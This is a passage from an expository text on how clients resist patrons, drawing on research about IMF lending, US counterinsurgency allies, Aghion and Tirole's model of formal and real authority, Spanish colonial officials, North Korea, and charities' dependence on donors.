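The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, carries out its threats to suspend lending. Stone cites research by IMF staff which found that 70 per cent of programmes in the 1990s were interrupted at some point because the borrower had not complied. Suspension is usually automatic when a country misses a target. Lending resumes only when the Executive Board agrees, and the Board may soften the conditions when it does. The Board represents member governments, and the large donors have the most influence on it.

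Stone used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study how long these suspensions lasted. If the Fund were enforcing its conditions strictly, the length should depend on whether the country had put its economy in order. Instead, the indicators the Fund uses to judge compliance did not predict it, and ties to rich countries did:

- **American aid.** By Stone's best estimate, a country with the least aid would wait almost 24 months and one with the most under six. The data are noisy, and Stone can be confident only that the difference is at least 4.7 months.
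- **The CFA franc zone.** Members of this currency area, which France guarantees, waited almost 17 months less.
- **The Commonwealth.** Members waited about a year less, but the true figure could be anything from two weeks to two years.
- **Votes at the United Nations.** Countries that voted like France had shorter suspensions. Voting like the United States made no clear difference.

Stone explains this with a repeated game much like the one above. The Fund gains the same reputation for toughness whichever borrower it punishes, but it loses more by punishing an important one, because its donors want that country kept afloat. The Fund therefore punishes important borrowers lightly, and they break their promises more often. The results for American aid support this. Countries that received no American aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid peaked.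 The effects of French and Commonwealth ties on how often programmes broke down were too uncertain to count as support.

Stone found that the Fund's enforcement was weakest where donor governments cared most and watched most closely. If the Fund were lax because its staff like to lend, as other economists had argued, enforcement should have been strictest there. The donors themselves were weakening the threat, so Stone wants the Fund to be more independent of them.

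Unlike the recipient in Buchanan's table, the important borrowers in Stone's model would also gain if the lender could commit to being strict. They want investors' confidence but are tempted each year to break their promises, and a credible threat of punishment would help them resist. So a client's leverage over its patron may leave both worse off.

Later research supports parts of this picture and questions others. Stone, in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, found that American influence limited the conditions on loans only for important countries that were vulnerable enough to call on it. Ferry and Zeitz found that borrowers that mattered to the Fund's major shareholders needed fewer negotiations to get a loan. But Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know*, argue that much of the evidence for American dominance depends on using votes at the United Nations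 to measure how close countries are to the United States. When they used shared treaties and membership of international organisations instead, the evidence was mixed, and in some cases countries less close to the United States were more likely to get a programme. Average closeness to five major powers often explained the results just as well as closeness to the United States alone.

This criticism does less damage to Stone's African study than to some others. Copelovitch and Powers studied who gets loans and on what terms, whereas Stone studied how long punishment lasts, and his main result about the United States came from aid rather than votes. Aid is also an imperfect measure, since the United States may give it to countries that the Fund would have treated gently anyway.

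### Conditions and inducements

If threats are so often empty, a patron might do better to be generous and hope for cooperation in return. Ladwig (2016), in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, compared the two approaches in El Salvador, where the United States switched between threats and generosity several times while backing the government in a civil war. Ladwig's later book adds the Philippines and South Vietnam. In each country the United States wanted reforms that it thought would weaken an insurgency, such as a less corrupt army or fairer elections. Local rulers could find these reforms as threatening as the insurgents.

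| Case | American approach | What it asked for | What the client did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1946–54 | Conditions | Higher taxes, a minimum wage, army reform | Largely complied |
| South Vietnam, 1955–63 | Almost entirely inducement | A broader government, army reform | Very little |
| El Salvador under Carter | Conditions | Elections | Moved towards them |
| El Salvador, 1981–83 | Inducement | Political and military reform | Little |
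| El Salvador, 1983–84 | Conditions | Reforms, by ultimatum | Reformed; held the 1984 election |
| El Salvador, mid to late 1980s | Inducement | Continued reform | Stopped reforming; violence rose |
| El Salvador, around 1990 | Conditions | Peace talks, prosecution of the killers of six Jesuit priests | Largely complied |

At the end of 1983, Vice President George H. W. Bush flew to San Salvador in secret and told the government what it had to do to keep receiving aid. A 2018 NDU Press review of Ladwig's book reports that clients almost always complied when the United States attached conditions and never when it offered inducements alone.

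El Salvador is the most useful of the three cases because the client stayed the same while the approach changed. But by 1990 the Cold War was also ending, so the United States had less to lose if the government fell, and in the game, that alone would make its threats more believable. Washington may also have chosen to set conditions when it already expected them to work. And a client can comply without the policy succeeding. War on the Rocks attributes the end of the military stalemate in El Salvador largely to developments that had little to do with the American-backed campaign.

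Ladwig's results are easy to reconcile with Svensson's. The World Bank wrote conditions into its loans but paid even when borrowers didn't meet them, while Bush delivered his conditions in person to a government desperate for aid. In South Vietnam, a real cut risked bringing down the government. When Washington suspended part of its aid in October 1963, South Vietnamese generals took it as encouragement and overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem within weeks.

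### Did researchers pick clients that resisted?

The cases studied may be a biased sample. We remember Thieu because he refused, while many obedient clients never made the news. Famous refusals show only that refusal is possible, not how common it is.

But Svensson's sample of 200 programmes and Stone's 53 countries do not have this problem, because neither researcher picked governments for having resisted. Ladwig's cases include compliance as well as refusal, and so do those in Dalton's *Smart Conditions* (2016), which sorts cases by how much the donor and the recipient each stood to lose. The United Kingdom, which had little to lose in Sierra Leone in 2007, changed the behaviour of a government that had a lot to lose. In El Salvador both sides had a lot to lose, and Dalton calls the results mixed, while Ladwig's account is more favourable to conditions.

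Even a broad sample leaves out cases where patrons dropped a demand in advance or clients complied before anyone threatened them. Governments also choose whether to borrow, and those that expect lenient treatment may be more willing to accept conditions they don't intend to meet.

Results from aid may not fully apply to other patrons. Aid agencies must spend their budgets and often care about the people they would cut off. A company that can sell the same goods to another buyer the next day loses much less by stopping supply, so its threats should be easier to believe.

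## Control over information and execution

A client that expects punishment for refusing a demand can agree to it and then do nothing. It can also concede the patron's right to decide and still settle the matter itself, because it knows more than the patron or because it does the work. The patron may not find out that anything is wrong, so it may never have to choose whether to carry out a threat.

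### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of how one party can hold formal authority (the right to decide) while another holds real authority (control over the decision). Max Weber had observed that officials may have substantial control over an organisation they don't own, and Aghion and Tirole trace that control to what the officials know. They give the example of top executives who often just approve the projects their divisions propose.

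Suppose a foundation's grant gives it the right to approve where a charity builds its next clinic. At first all the possible sites look alike, and each side knows that at least one would be a disaster for it, so neither would pick at random. Both investigate, and in the model each side learns either everything about the sites or nothing. If the foundation learns about them, it picks the site it likes best, whatever the charity proposes. If only the charity learns about them, it proposes its own favourite and the foundation approves. If neither does, the charity doesn't build.

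The foundation has a 0.3 chance of learning about the sites, and the charity independently has a 0.8 chance. These numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's choice | 0.3 | 30% |
| Charity's choice | (1 − 0.3) × 0.8 | 56% |
| No clinic | (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.8) | 14% |

The charity has no right to decide anything, but it gets its way nearly twice as often as the foundation. The foundation's minutes would still record its approval of every clinic.

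An uninformed foundation approves the charity's favourite site because it expects to gain something from it, even if another site would suit the foundation better. Approving blindly would be risky if the charity might propose a site that was worse for the foundation than no clinic. Aghion and Tirole point out that the foundation could then use its right of approval to get information, by agreeing only after the charity had shown that the site would not leave the foundation worse off. This works only if the foundation can check the evidence.

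The model is mainly about superiors and subordinates, though Aghion and Tirole also mention a supranational authority and a country. Most patrons have less formal authority over a client than a boss has over an employee. Their position is often closer to a variant of the model in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. If reversing the choice of site would cost the foundation 30, it will accept any choice that leaves it less than 30 worse off.

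### What closer monitoring does

The foundation could try to learn more, but this affects how hard the charity works. The charity investigates sites because it hopes to build on the one it prefers, and it has less to gain if the foundation is likely to overrule it. In the model, the charity chooses its effort so that

(1 − E) × b = g′(e)

Here E is the foundation's chance of learning about the sites, e is the charity's chance, and b is what the charity's favourite site is worth to it. g′(e) is the extra cost to the charity of raising e slightly. If the charity's total cost rises with the square of e, then e is proportional to 1 − E. For example, if e is 0.8 when E is 0.3, doubling E to 0.6 cuts e to about 0.46.

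| | Light monitoring | Close monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation learns about the sites | 30% | 60% |
| Charity learns about the sites | 80% | 46% |
| Foundation's choice | 30% | 60% |
| Charity's choice | 56% | 18% |
| No clinic | 14% | 22% |

Suppose the foundation values its own favourite site at 100 and the charity's favourite at 60. Close monitoring raises the foundation's expected result from about 64 to 71. It would have risen to 79 if the charity had kept working as hard as before. If the foundation valued the charity's favourite at 90, close monitoring would lower its expected result from about 80 to 76, even before it paid for the extra investigation. A patron that mostly agrees with its client may therefore do better to investigate less.

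However, a superior's promise not to look is hard to believe. Aghion and Tirole suggest that the superior can make it believable by taking on more subordinates than it can properly supervise, and in their model the best-run firm is always overloaded in this sense. Urgency also protects the subordinate, because a superior with little time checks less carefully. A client might try to exploit this by submitting its proposals late, but that could make a suspicious patron look harder.

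Checking discourages effort when nobody knows the right answer in advance. When both sides already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, Aghion and Tirole accept that more checking makes people behave better. Auditors looking for stolen grant money should therefore improve a charity's conduct, but advisers who second-guess every site it chooses may make it stop looking for good ones.

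The charity can also decide how much to tell the foundation. If the charity's favourite site is worth 100 to it and the foundation's favourite is worth 50 to it, the charity gets 50 when the foundation knows about the sites. When the foundation doesn't know, the charity gets 100 with probability 0.8, an average of 80, so it has a good reason to keep quiet. If the foundation's favourite were worth 90 to the charity, the charity would gain by helping the foundation investigate.

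A charity with the legal right to choose its own sites would have less reason to hide information from the foundation, which could no longer overrule it and might suggest a decent site when the charity had found none. A patron may therefore learn more after giving up its right to decide. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in every version of their model. For example, an independent client might hide that it agrees with the patron so it can bargain for more money.

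### Forms of evasion

Christine Oliver (1991), in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes*, listed five ways organisations respond to outside pressure, from the most passive to the most active. In the examples here, the foundation wants the charity to close its rural clinics.

| Response | What the charity might do |
|---|---|
| Acquiesce | Close the clinics |
| Compromise | Close half of them, or bargain for more time |
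| Avoid | Rename the clinics "outreach posts" and keep visitors away |
| Defy | Announce that the clinics will stay open |
| Manipulate | Get a supporter of rural medicine onto the foundation's board |

Oliver expected organisations to give way more readily when they depended on whoever made the demand, and to resist more when different parties made conflicting demands. The list is ordered by how actively an organisation resists, not by how much the patron gets. A foundation may get half of what it wants from a charity that bargains openly and nothing from one that avoids the issue, although avoidance is often harder to notice.

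### "I obey but do not comply"

Officials in Spain's American and Asian colonies could lawfully set aside an order from the king by declaring "obedezco pero no cumplo" ("I obey but do not comply"). Phelan (2018), in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, the Spanish translation of a 1960 article, describes this as a regular procedure with roots in the Roman legal idea that a prince cannot will injustice. With these words, the official recognised the king's right to command but took responsibility for delaying the order until the king knew about local conditions that might make it unjust.

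The law allowed senior officials to delay orders that might cause injustice or serious social conflict. They had to justify the delay immediately to the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain. The Council could repeat the order unchanged or amend it along the lines they suggested. If it repeated the order, they could delay it again and hope the matter would eventually be forgotten. An official who misused this power risked a reprimand, demotion, dismissal or prison.

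Phelan's main example comes from Mexico. Epidemics from 1576 to 1579 killed a large part of the Indigenous population, and the colony came to rely on forced labour drafts to feed its cities. Royal orders in 1601 and 1609 called for drastic cuts in the work demanded of Indigenous people. The viceroys and the high court accepted many of the arguments for the cuts but expected them to cause famine in the cities, so they acknowledged the king's authority without carrying out his orders. Their decision harmed Indigenous workers, which shows that a client's autonomy can harm people whom the patron is trying to protect.

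The formula gave colonial officials real authority, much as the charity's knowledge does in the model. The Council knew little about local conditions, and a letter and its reply took one to two years. According to Phelan, the new instructions usually reflected the officials' views to some extent. But officials also had to tell the Council why an order would not work, which it needed to know to write a better one. Gloël and Morong (2025) describe appeals to a misinformed king in different territories of the Spanish monarchy and in the Crown's relations with Indigenous people.

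Contradictory orders gave officials more discretion. The Crown wanted them to protect Indigenous people and keep the colonies profitable, and when they could not do both, they chose which to do. Phelan took this idea from Andrew Gunder Frank's work on Soviet industry, where managers also faced more rules than they could meet. But contradictory rules also helped the officials' superiors. An official who could not follow every rule had always broken one, so the Council could find grounds to punish him whenever it wanted.

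### When the patron could do the work itself

Information matters less when the patron can see what the client is doing but can't do the job without the client. In *Why Allies Rebel*, the political scientist Barbara Elias (2020) studied this in wars where a foreign power sent troops to help a local government fight insurgents. *Coercing an Ally* (Porter 2019) reports that Elias chose nine wars that each killed at least a thousand of the foreign power's soldiers.

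For five of the wars, Elias used thousands of American, Soviet and Indian government documents to identify 460 specific requests from the foreign power to its local ally. The five were the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and India's intervention in Sri Lanka. Elias studied the other four from secondary sources. International Affairs Review's *Why Allies Rebel*, a review of the book, lists these four as Egypt in Yemen, Syria in Lebanon, Cuba in Angola and Vietnam in Cambodia.

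Local allies complied fully with about a third of their patron's requests, partly with another third, and not at all with the rest. Elias found similar rates across the wars, which suggests that a few stubborn leaders do not fully explain the pattern. Classing every response as obedience or rebellion would miss the middle third, where allies did enough to say that they had acted.

Elias argues that whether allies comply with requests they agree with and refuse those they don't depends on whether the patron needs their help to carry out the request. According to *The Critical Ally*, Elias's earlier dissertation, when the patron could act alone, an ally that wants the policy tends to leave the work to the patron, while an ally that dislikes it tends to take part, because otherwise the patron may go ahead without it.

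| | Patron could do it alone | Patron needs the client |
|---|---|---|
| Both want it done | Client tends to leave the work to the patron | Client has a reason to do the work |
| Client objects | Client tends to take part so as not to be bypassed | Client can refuse |

If both governments want a road and the patron has engineers in the country, the local government can wait for them to build it and spend its own money on something else. But if the patron wants the local army to promote officers on merit, only the local government can do that, and a minister who owes his position to his friends in the army can leave them in place. An ally that objects to something the patron can do alone is in Thieu's position in January 1973, when holding out would have left him with no say. In a review of the book, the political scientist Giuseppe Spatafora writes that the patron has significant leverage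 only in this last case, where the two sides disagree and the patron could act alone.

A client that shares its patron's aims may still leave the work to the patron. In an earlier article, Elias examined 144 American requests to allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan for contributions to their common security. The allies left the work to the United States 45 per cent of the time. How likely they were to do so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. If American troops clear a road of insurgents, for example, the local government can use it whether or not its own soldiers helped. Elias makes a related point in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Local Partners Are Not Proxies*, arguing against the advice that Washington should just choose partners whose interests match its own.

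Elias also accounts for allies that could not do what the patron asked, and expects allies to comply more when insurgents pose an acute threat. Inability can be hard to distinguish from unwillingness, since a government that doesn't want to prosecute corrupt officials can say its courts are too weak.

The 460 requests come largely from the patrons' own files. If a client successfully hid a failure from its patron, the files would record it as compliance. Like the aid data, the files miss demands that patrons dropped before making them. Patrons that had lost a thousand soldiers were deeply committed to these wars, so their clients may have found it easier to refuse than most clients would.

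Evasion did not always harm the patron. Elias found that compliance had little effect on who won, partly because the foreign power's advice was not always good. Sri Lanka's government was capable enough both to fight insurgents and to resist India's instructions. In an interview for Perry World House's *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), Elias says that India first backed the Tamil insurgents and then joined the government's side. Sri Lanka took Indian money and weapons, and at one point worked with the insurgents to get the Indian army to leave. Elias notes that the United States contradicts itself by wanting clients that are strong and self-sufficient but also deferential.

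### Inspectors, advisers and targets

Patrons can take back some of this control. At the end of their term, most of the Spanish Crown's officials faced a public judicial review, the *residencia*, in which anyone could bring accusations. The Council could also order a secret investigation, the *visita*, at any time. Judges, treasury officials and bishops wrote directly to Spain, so a viceroy could not easily stop bad news from reaching the Council.

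The Marquess of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared these inspections to gusts of wind in the street, which only stir up dust and rubbish and make people cover their heads. Phelan thinks the Council would have disagreed. It enforced some rules and ignored others, but officials always knew that an investigator might come, which kept them attentive to what their superiors really wanted. The inspections did not close the gap between law and practice, and Phelan thinks the empire could not have worked without that gap.

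A patron can also place its own people inside the client, where they see decisions before anyone writes a report. Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2018), in *Small Footprint, Small Payoff*, studied American programmes that train, advise and equip foreign armies without sending many troops. They conclude that these programmes can achieve modest results at best, and only if the United States is intrusive and attaches conditions, which it rarely does. Biddle (2017), in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, attributes the problem to differences between the interests of the United States and those of its usual partners. If an adviser finds that a general is selling fuel, someone must still be willing to withhold the next delivery to stop the sale.

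By Elias's reasoning, a client that shares the patron's aims may leave its work to embedded staff if they are able to do it. *The USA in Afghanistan* (2020), the chapter of Elias's book on that war, covers 148 American requests from 2001 to 2011 and describes a pattern of free-riding that did not appear in the other wars.

Precise demands are harder to evade than vague ones. "Hold an election by March" leaves a government much less room than "make progress against corruption" or Congress's broad conditions on aid to Pakistan. But a precise target constrains only what the patron measures, so a government can still hold the election on time after jailing the main opposition candidate.

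Measuring results may even increase the client's real authority over everything else. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office gave its mature businesses little attention and managed them through budgets and bonuses. It was much more involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Similarly, a foundation that pays for each child vaccinated has less reason to ask where the clinics are, although if it cares about location, the number of vaccinations is the wrong measure.

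A patron that can replace its client doesn't need that particular client to carry out its wishes, so it moves towards the side of Elias's table where it could act alone. But the replacement will often know things that the patron doesn't. The Spanish Crown could dismiss a viceroy, but the next one would be just as far from Spain and receive the same contradictory orders. He would also work with middle-ranking officials who had served under several viceroys and knew how to influence them. Replacing the client works best when another party can do the job and the patron can judge its performance, which is easier with a steel supplier than with a government.

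### Open refusal and concealment

An official who used the Spanish formula told the Council which order was not in force and why. Falsely reporting that the labour drafts had stopped would have had the same result in Mexico for a time, but the Council would have known much less.

Open refusal lets the patron punish the client immediately. Concealment postpones that risk, so it is most tempting to a client that believes the patron's threats. But a patron that discovers the concealment also has to doubt what the client said about other matters.

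The clinic example shows roughly how much influence the charity could lose by being caught lying. Suppose the foundation initially values the charity's favourite site at 60 and its own at 100, then lowers the 60 to 20 after catching the charity lying about a past project. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal investigates harder when it expects less from the agent's choices. If the foundation's investigation costs also rise with the square of its effort, its chance of learning about the sites goes from 30 to about 51 per cent. The charity responds by putting in less effort, and the share of cases in which its choice prevails falls from 56 to 27 per cent. If the foundation came to expect actual harm from the charity's choices, it would no longer approve them without proof.

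A party that has lied may also get no credit for complying later. Iraq had this problem after the Gulf War of 1991, although it was an adversary of the governments behind the weapons inspections, not their client. It had to disclose and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It admitted mostly what inspectors already knew about, and it secretly destroyed much of the rest. The inspectors could not confirm that the weapons were gone, and the sanctions continued. Saddam Hussein came to think that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and he conceded less.

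## Other patrons and independent resources

A client that can get what it needs elsewhere, or live on its own savings for a while, has less reason to hide a refusal, because losing the patron's support would harm it less. South Vietnam had neither option, since no other country would have paid for its war and it could not pay for the war itself.

### Four ways to change the balance

In Emerson's theory, a weaker party can make the relation more equal in four ways, because two things can change for each party: how much it wants the other's resource and how easily it can get that resource elsewhere.

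- **Need it less.** A charity that drops its plan for a hospital no longer needs a grant large enough to build one. Emerson expected this mainly where circumstances blocked the other three ways.
- **Find alternatives.** A house builder can look for a second lender, much as OpenAI began using clouds other than Microsoft's.
- **Combine with other dependants.** Workers who form a union make it harder for an employer to replace one of them with another.
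- **Make the patron value the relation more.** Emerson thought groups did this by giving status to their most valued members, since prestige costs little to give and people want it badly. A charity might name a clinic after the foundation's chairman.

Finding alternatives is different from forming a coalition, though the two are easy to confuse. In Emerson's example, a child, A, plays with both B and C, who don't know each other. If B and C become friends, each has someone else to play with when A is difficult. They form a coalition only if they deal with A jointly, for example by agreeing that neither will play with A unless A takes turns.

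A coalition also limits its members. *The problem of dependence*, a set of lecture notes based mainly on Davis and Cobb, ranks joining an association as somewhat more constraining than finding another supplier but far less so than a merger. A client can also offer the patron a seat on its board, which gives the patron a stake in the client's survival but means "trading sovereignty for support".

The four ways leave the client in different positions. In the earlier example, the charity's dependence on the foundation was 5 and the foundation's dependence on the charity was 1. The charity could reach equality by cutting its own dependence to 1, which would lower mutual dependence to 2 and let either side leave easily. It could also raise the foundation's dependence to 5, which would raise mutual dependence to 10. The foundation then couldn't easily drop the charity, but it would have more reason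 to want control of the charity, as General Motors did with Fisher Body.

### What an unused alternative is worth

In the game about the corrupt generals, the client gets 10 if it refuses and keeps its support, 6 if it complies, and 0 if the patron cuts it off. Suppose another patron would now take the client on after a cut, leaving it with V instead of 0. If the client thinks the chance of a cut is p, refusing is worth

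10 × (1 − p) + V × p

on average, so it complies only if p is above 4 / (10 − V).

| Value of the alternative (V) | Chance of a cut above which the client complies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 6 or more | It never complies |

A client with an alternative worth 5 would rather comply with its patron than use the alternative. Even so, it will hold out until a cut in support is twice as likely as it would need to be to make a client with no alternative comply. Because the client may never switch, anyone who looked only at who was paying it would miss the reason for its defiance.

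But an alternative source of support can also make the patron's threat to cut off support more believable. A patron that kept paying because it feared the client's collapse has less to fear if another source would keep the client running. However, if the client would turn to the patron's rival, cutting it off harms the patron more than before.

To be a real alternative, another patron must first be able to provide support before the client's own resources run out. If a new grant takes nine months to arrange, it could save a charity with nine months of savings but not one with four. A client's own resources therefore matter even when they are far too small to replace the patron's, because they let it survive until someone else steps in.

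Switching also costs money. An army trained on American weapons would need different ammunition, spare parts and instructors if it turned to another supplier. If the new patron's support is worth 8 and switching costs 3, the alternative is worth only 5.

Finally, the alternatives may want the same things as the patron. A second foundation that also dislikes rural clinics won't help the charity keep them open, though it may help in other disputes. Funders can also leave together, and a charity with ten donors is not much safer than a charity with one if all ten are cutting their budgets. Accountability Lab's *One year on* (2026) describes how, after a year of shrinking aid, programmes stopped abruptly and local organisations in the global South withdrew from the communities they served. Those that remained collaborated more, which is close to Emerson's third way.

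### Why three suppliers may be worse than one

Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of stopping in a given year, for reasons unrelated to the others.

| What the client needs to keep working | Chance that work stops |
|---|---|
| Its only supplier | 10% |
| Any one of three suppliers | 0.1% |
| Any two of three suppliers | 2.8% |
| All three suppliers | 27.1% |

A clinic that gets drugs from one donor, salaries from another and fuel from a third needs all three. It is more likely to close than a clinic with one donor who pays for everything, and any of its three donors can threaten to close it. A charity funded equally by three foundations is in the same position if it can't run on two of the grants. The same is true of an AI developer such as Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from several cloud companies, if none of them could quickly take over another's share of the work.

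These figures assume that the suppliers act separately. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a government orders all three to stop, the client that needs only one of them faces a risk of about 5.1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Almost all of that risk comes from the government, so a fourth supplier under the same government would hardly reduce it.

### North Korea between Moscow and Beijing

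North Korea depended heavily on the Soviet Union and China but refused important requests from both. During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, the Soviet Union supplied it with weapons and Chinese troops saved it from defeat. Afterwards it needed aid from both countries to rebuild.

At first, having two patrons did not protect North Korea. In August 1956, a group of officials, many with Soviet or Chinese ties, criticised the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, at a party meeting. Kim had them expelled, and several fled to China. The next month the Soviet Union and China sent Anastas Mikoyan and Peng Dehuai to Pyongyang together, and Kim gave in and reinstated the officials. The patrons wanted the same thing, so he couldn't turn to one for help against the other. Andrei Lankov's *Crisis in North Korea* (2005) is a history of the affair.

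The joint pressure did not last. Kim resumed the purge over the next two years, and in 1957 Mao Zedong apologised to him for the interference. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union and China were openly quarrelling. In July 1961 Kim signed defence treaties with both of them within a week.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What North Korea did |
|---|---|---|
| Both, 1956 | Kim's critics back in their posts | Reinstated them, then purged them |
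| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Support against China, and full membership of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc | Sided with China and stayed out of Comecon |
| China, late 1960s | A break with Moscow | Took Soviet aid and declared its independence from both |

Nikita Khrushchev responded to these refusals by sharply cutting Soviet aid, and China could not supply modern weapons and machinery of the same quality. After Khrushchev fell in October 1964, his successors resumed aid even though North Korea had not condemned China. North Korea's relations with Beijing then deteriorated. Chinese Red Guards denounced Kim during the Cultural Revolution, and relations recovered only around 1970, when Premier Zhou Enlai visited Pyongyang.

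The Soviet cut shows that the threat was real, and that North Korea could survive it with China's help. The quarrel also gave each patron a reason to come back, since otherwise it would have left North Korea to its rival. But Kim had other protection. Chinese troops left in 1958, and the purges had removed the people through whom either patron might have replaced him. North Korea also had mines and heavy industry of its own. We can't tell from this case alone how much the rivalry contributed to North Korea's autonomy.

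The end of the rivalry is better evidence. Moscow and Beijing restored normal relations in 1989. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and soon demanded payment at world prices in hard currency, and China recognised South Korea in 1992. North Korea objected strongly to both recognitions but could not stop them. The Soviet economic collapse also helps explain why the aid stopped, but North Korea no longer had a rival patron to turn to. Its economy shrank badly, and a famine followed in the mid-1990s.

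### When small states succeed

Few small states sit between two large, quarrelling neighbours. Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, argues that the number of great powers in the world matters less to a small state than its relations with the few that affect it most. For Moldova in the early 1990s, the most important of these was Russia. A second great power elsewhere is of little use to a state that can't realistically turn to it.

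Long proposes that a small state ask three questions about any goal it has in dealing with a great power:

- How far does the goal diverge from the great power's existing policy?
- How much do the great power's policymakers care about the issue?
- How far do they agree among themselves?

Different combinations call for different strategies, such as waiting patiently, redefining the problem or getting the issue onto the great power's agenda. In a review of the book, Marleku notes that openings come when larger states are distracted or divided. By this standard, North Korea's refusals in the 1960s look difficult, because the quarrel with China mattered enormously to Soviet leaders and they broadly agreed about it. A rival patron may therefore help most when the client has little hope of escaping its main patron's attention.

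Long tests the theory on security and economic policy with pairs of cases from the same region, one a success and one a failure. In Africa, Djibouti found new security partners while Gabon became more dependent. Rwanda kept considerable autonomy from its aid donors, while Zambia did not. The pairs help show what successful states did differently, but not how often small states succeed, because Long chose each pair to include one success and one failure.

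### Start-ups that take money from possible rivals

A start-up faces a similar problem when a large company in a related business offers to invest. The company may have money and factories that other investors lack, but it may also want the start-up's technology for itself. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) studied when start-ups take such money instead of relying only on safer investors. Venture capital firms are safer because they profit when the start-up does well.

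They followed 701 American technology start-ups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. A corporation invested in about one round in five. The table shows how much more likely corporate investment became when each factor rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the start-ups varied on that factor.

| Factor | Increase in the probability of corporate investment |
|---|---|
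| Amount of money the start-up needed | 10% |
| Need for manufacturing | 4% |
| Later round of fundraising | 4% |
| Industry in which trade secrets work well | 2% |

Waiting helps because a start-up with a finished product and settled plans is harder to copy or redirect. One venture capitalist warned that a start-up taking corporate money too early "becomes a development arm for the corporation". Strong patent protection made no significant difference, which surprised Katila and colleagues. They suggest this is because patents are expensive to enforce and disclose information a young firm would rather keep secret.

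The results show which start-ups took the money, but not whether their technology was safe afterwards. The secrecy measure came from a survey of research managers about whole industries, so it doesn't show what any particular start-up did. Corporations may also prefer later rounds simply because start-ups at that stage are less likely to fail.

Other investors can protect a start-up even if they can't replace the corporation. *How Do Social Defenses Work* (Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, 2014) used data on 700 young firms and found that start-ups with well-connected venture capital investors were more willing to take corporate money. The effect was strongest when the start-up lacked other defences. A corporation that steals from one start-up risks losing later deals with those investors, who can also warn their contacts. In Emerson's terms, the corporation now has more to lose from the relationship.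 An outside party can therefore protect a client without giving it money, as long as the patron needs that party's goodwill.

### How much autonomy firms gain

Firms can also start making what they used to buy, which Drees and Heugens call in-sourcing. Their synthesis compares its effect on autonomy with the effects of the other arrangements. The adjusted figures control for the firm's size, age, debt, dependence and earlier ties, and for the other arrangements in the table.

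| Arrangement | Correlation with autonomy | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Shared directors | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| In-sourcing | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 0.06 | None |
| Joint ventures | 0.05 | None |

These effects are small. Even the correlation for alliances accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in autonomy. Drees and Heugens point out that other major theories of organisations do no better.

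They expected alliances to do well because a firm can leave one fairly easily, while mergers and joint ventures tie up money that is hard to recover. The weak result for in-sourcing is more surprising. One possible reason is that a firm that makes its own parts still has to buy machines and materials, so it exchanges one supplier for several. It is also uncertain whether alliances increase autonomy, since firms that already have more autonomy may find it easier to form alliances.

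### Charities whose donors change their minds

A charity finds out how good its alternatives are when a donor changes priorities. *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors* (AbouAssi, 2012) studied four Lebanese organisations through several such changes. The economist Albert Hirschman had distinguished exit, voice and loyalty as responses to an unsatisfactory organisation, and AbouAssi added a fourth, adjustment.

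| Response | What the charity does |
|---|---|
| Exit | Stops seeking the donor's money |
| Voice | Tries to get its own priorities into the donor's plans |
| Adjustment | Changes its work enough to keep the grant while protecting its priorities |
| Loyalty | Does what the donor wants without considering anything else |

AbouAssi's dissertation mapped the connections among environmental organisations in Lebanon to test what predicts these choices. Organisations were more likely to adjust when the money was critical to them and came from few sources, as Emerson's theory predicts. But dependence made no difference to whether they chose voice over exit. Organisations that were more central in the network were more likely to choose voice. This resembles the finding that well-connected allies helped start-ups that had few other defences.

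Organisations can also respond differently to the same donor, even when it controls the funding priorities for all of them. *NGO Accountability from an NGO Perspective* (AbouAssi, 2019) found this in a comparison of three organisations, which also differed in how they saw the donor and what they thought it expected. All this evidence comes from one small country, and a study of working organisations can miss those that refused their donor and then closed.

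International charities based in the United States often have more potential sources of funding. For *Strategic Responses to Resource Dependence Among Transnational NGOs Registered in the United States* (2014), George Mitchell interviewed their leaders about how they dealt with funders. Some fitted their work to what donors wanted. Others spread their income over more sources or looked for money with fewer conditions. Some tried to influence the donors instead, by specialising in something donors needed, turning down unsuitable grants, or trying to change donors' views.

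All four of Emerson's ways appear in some form in these two bodies of research, though combining against a donor is the least prominent. Leaders may exaggerate their independence in interviews, or fail to notice that their charity's mission has changed over the years to suit the grants.

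## Rules and ownership structures that limit what a client can concede

A charity that turns down an unsuitable grant this year may accept one next year if it is short of money. If its founding deed forbids such grants, donors have less reason to press it to accept one. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued more generally that a negotiator who cannot concede may do better than one who can.

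Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer insists he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. If the seller learns of the bet, he can sell for $16,000 or not sell.

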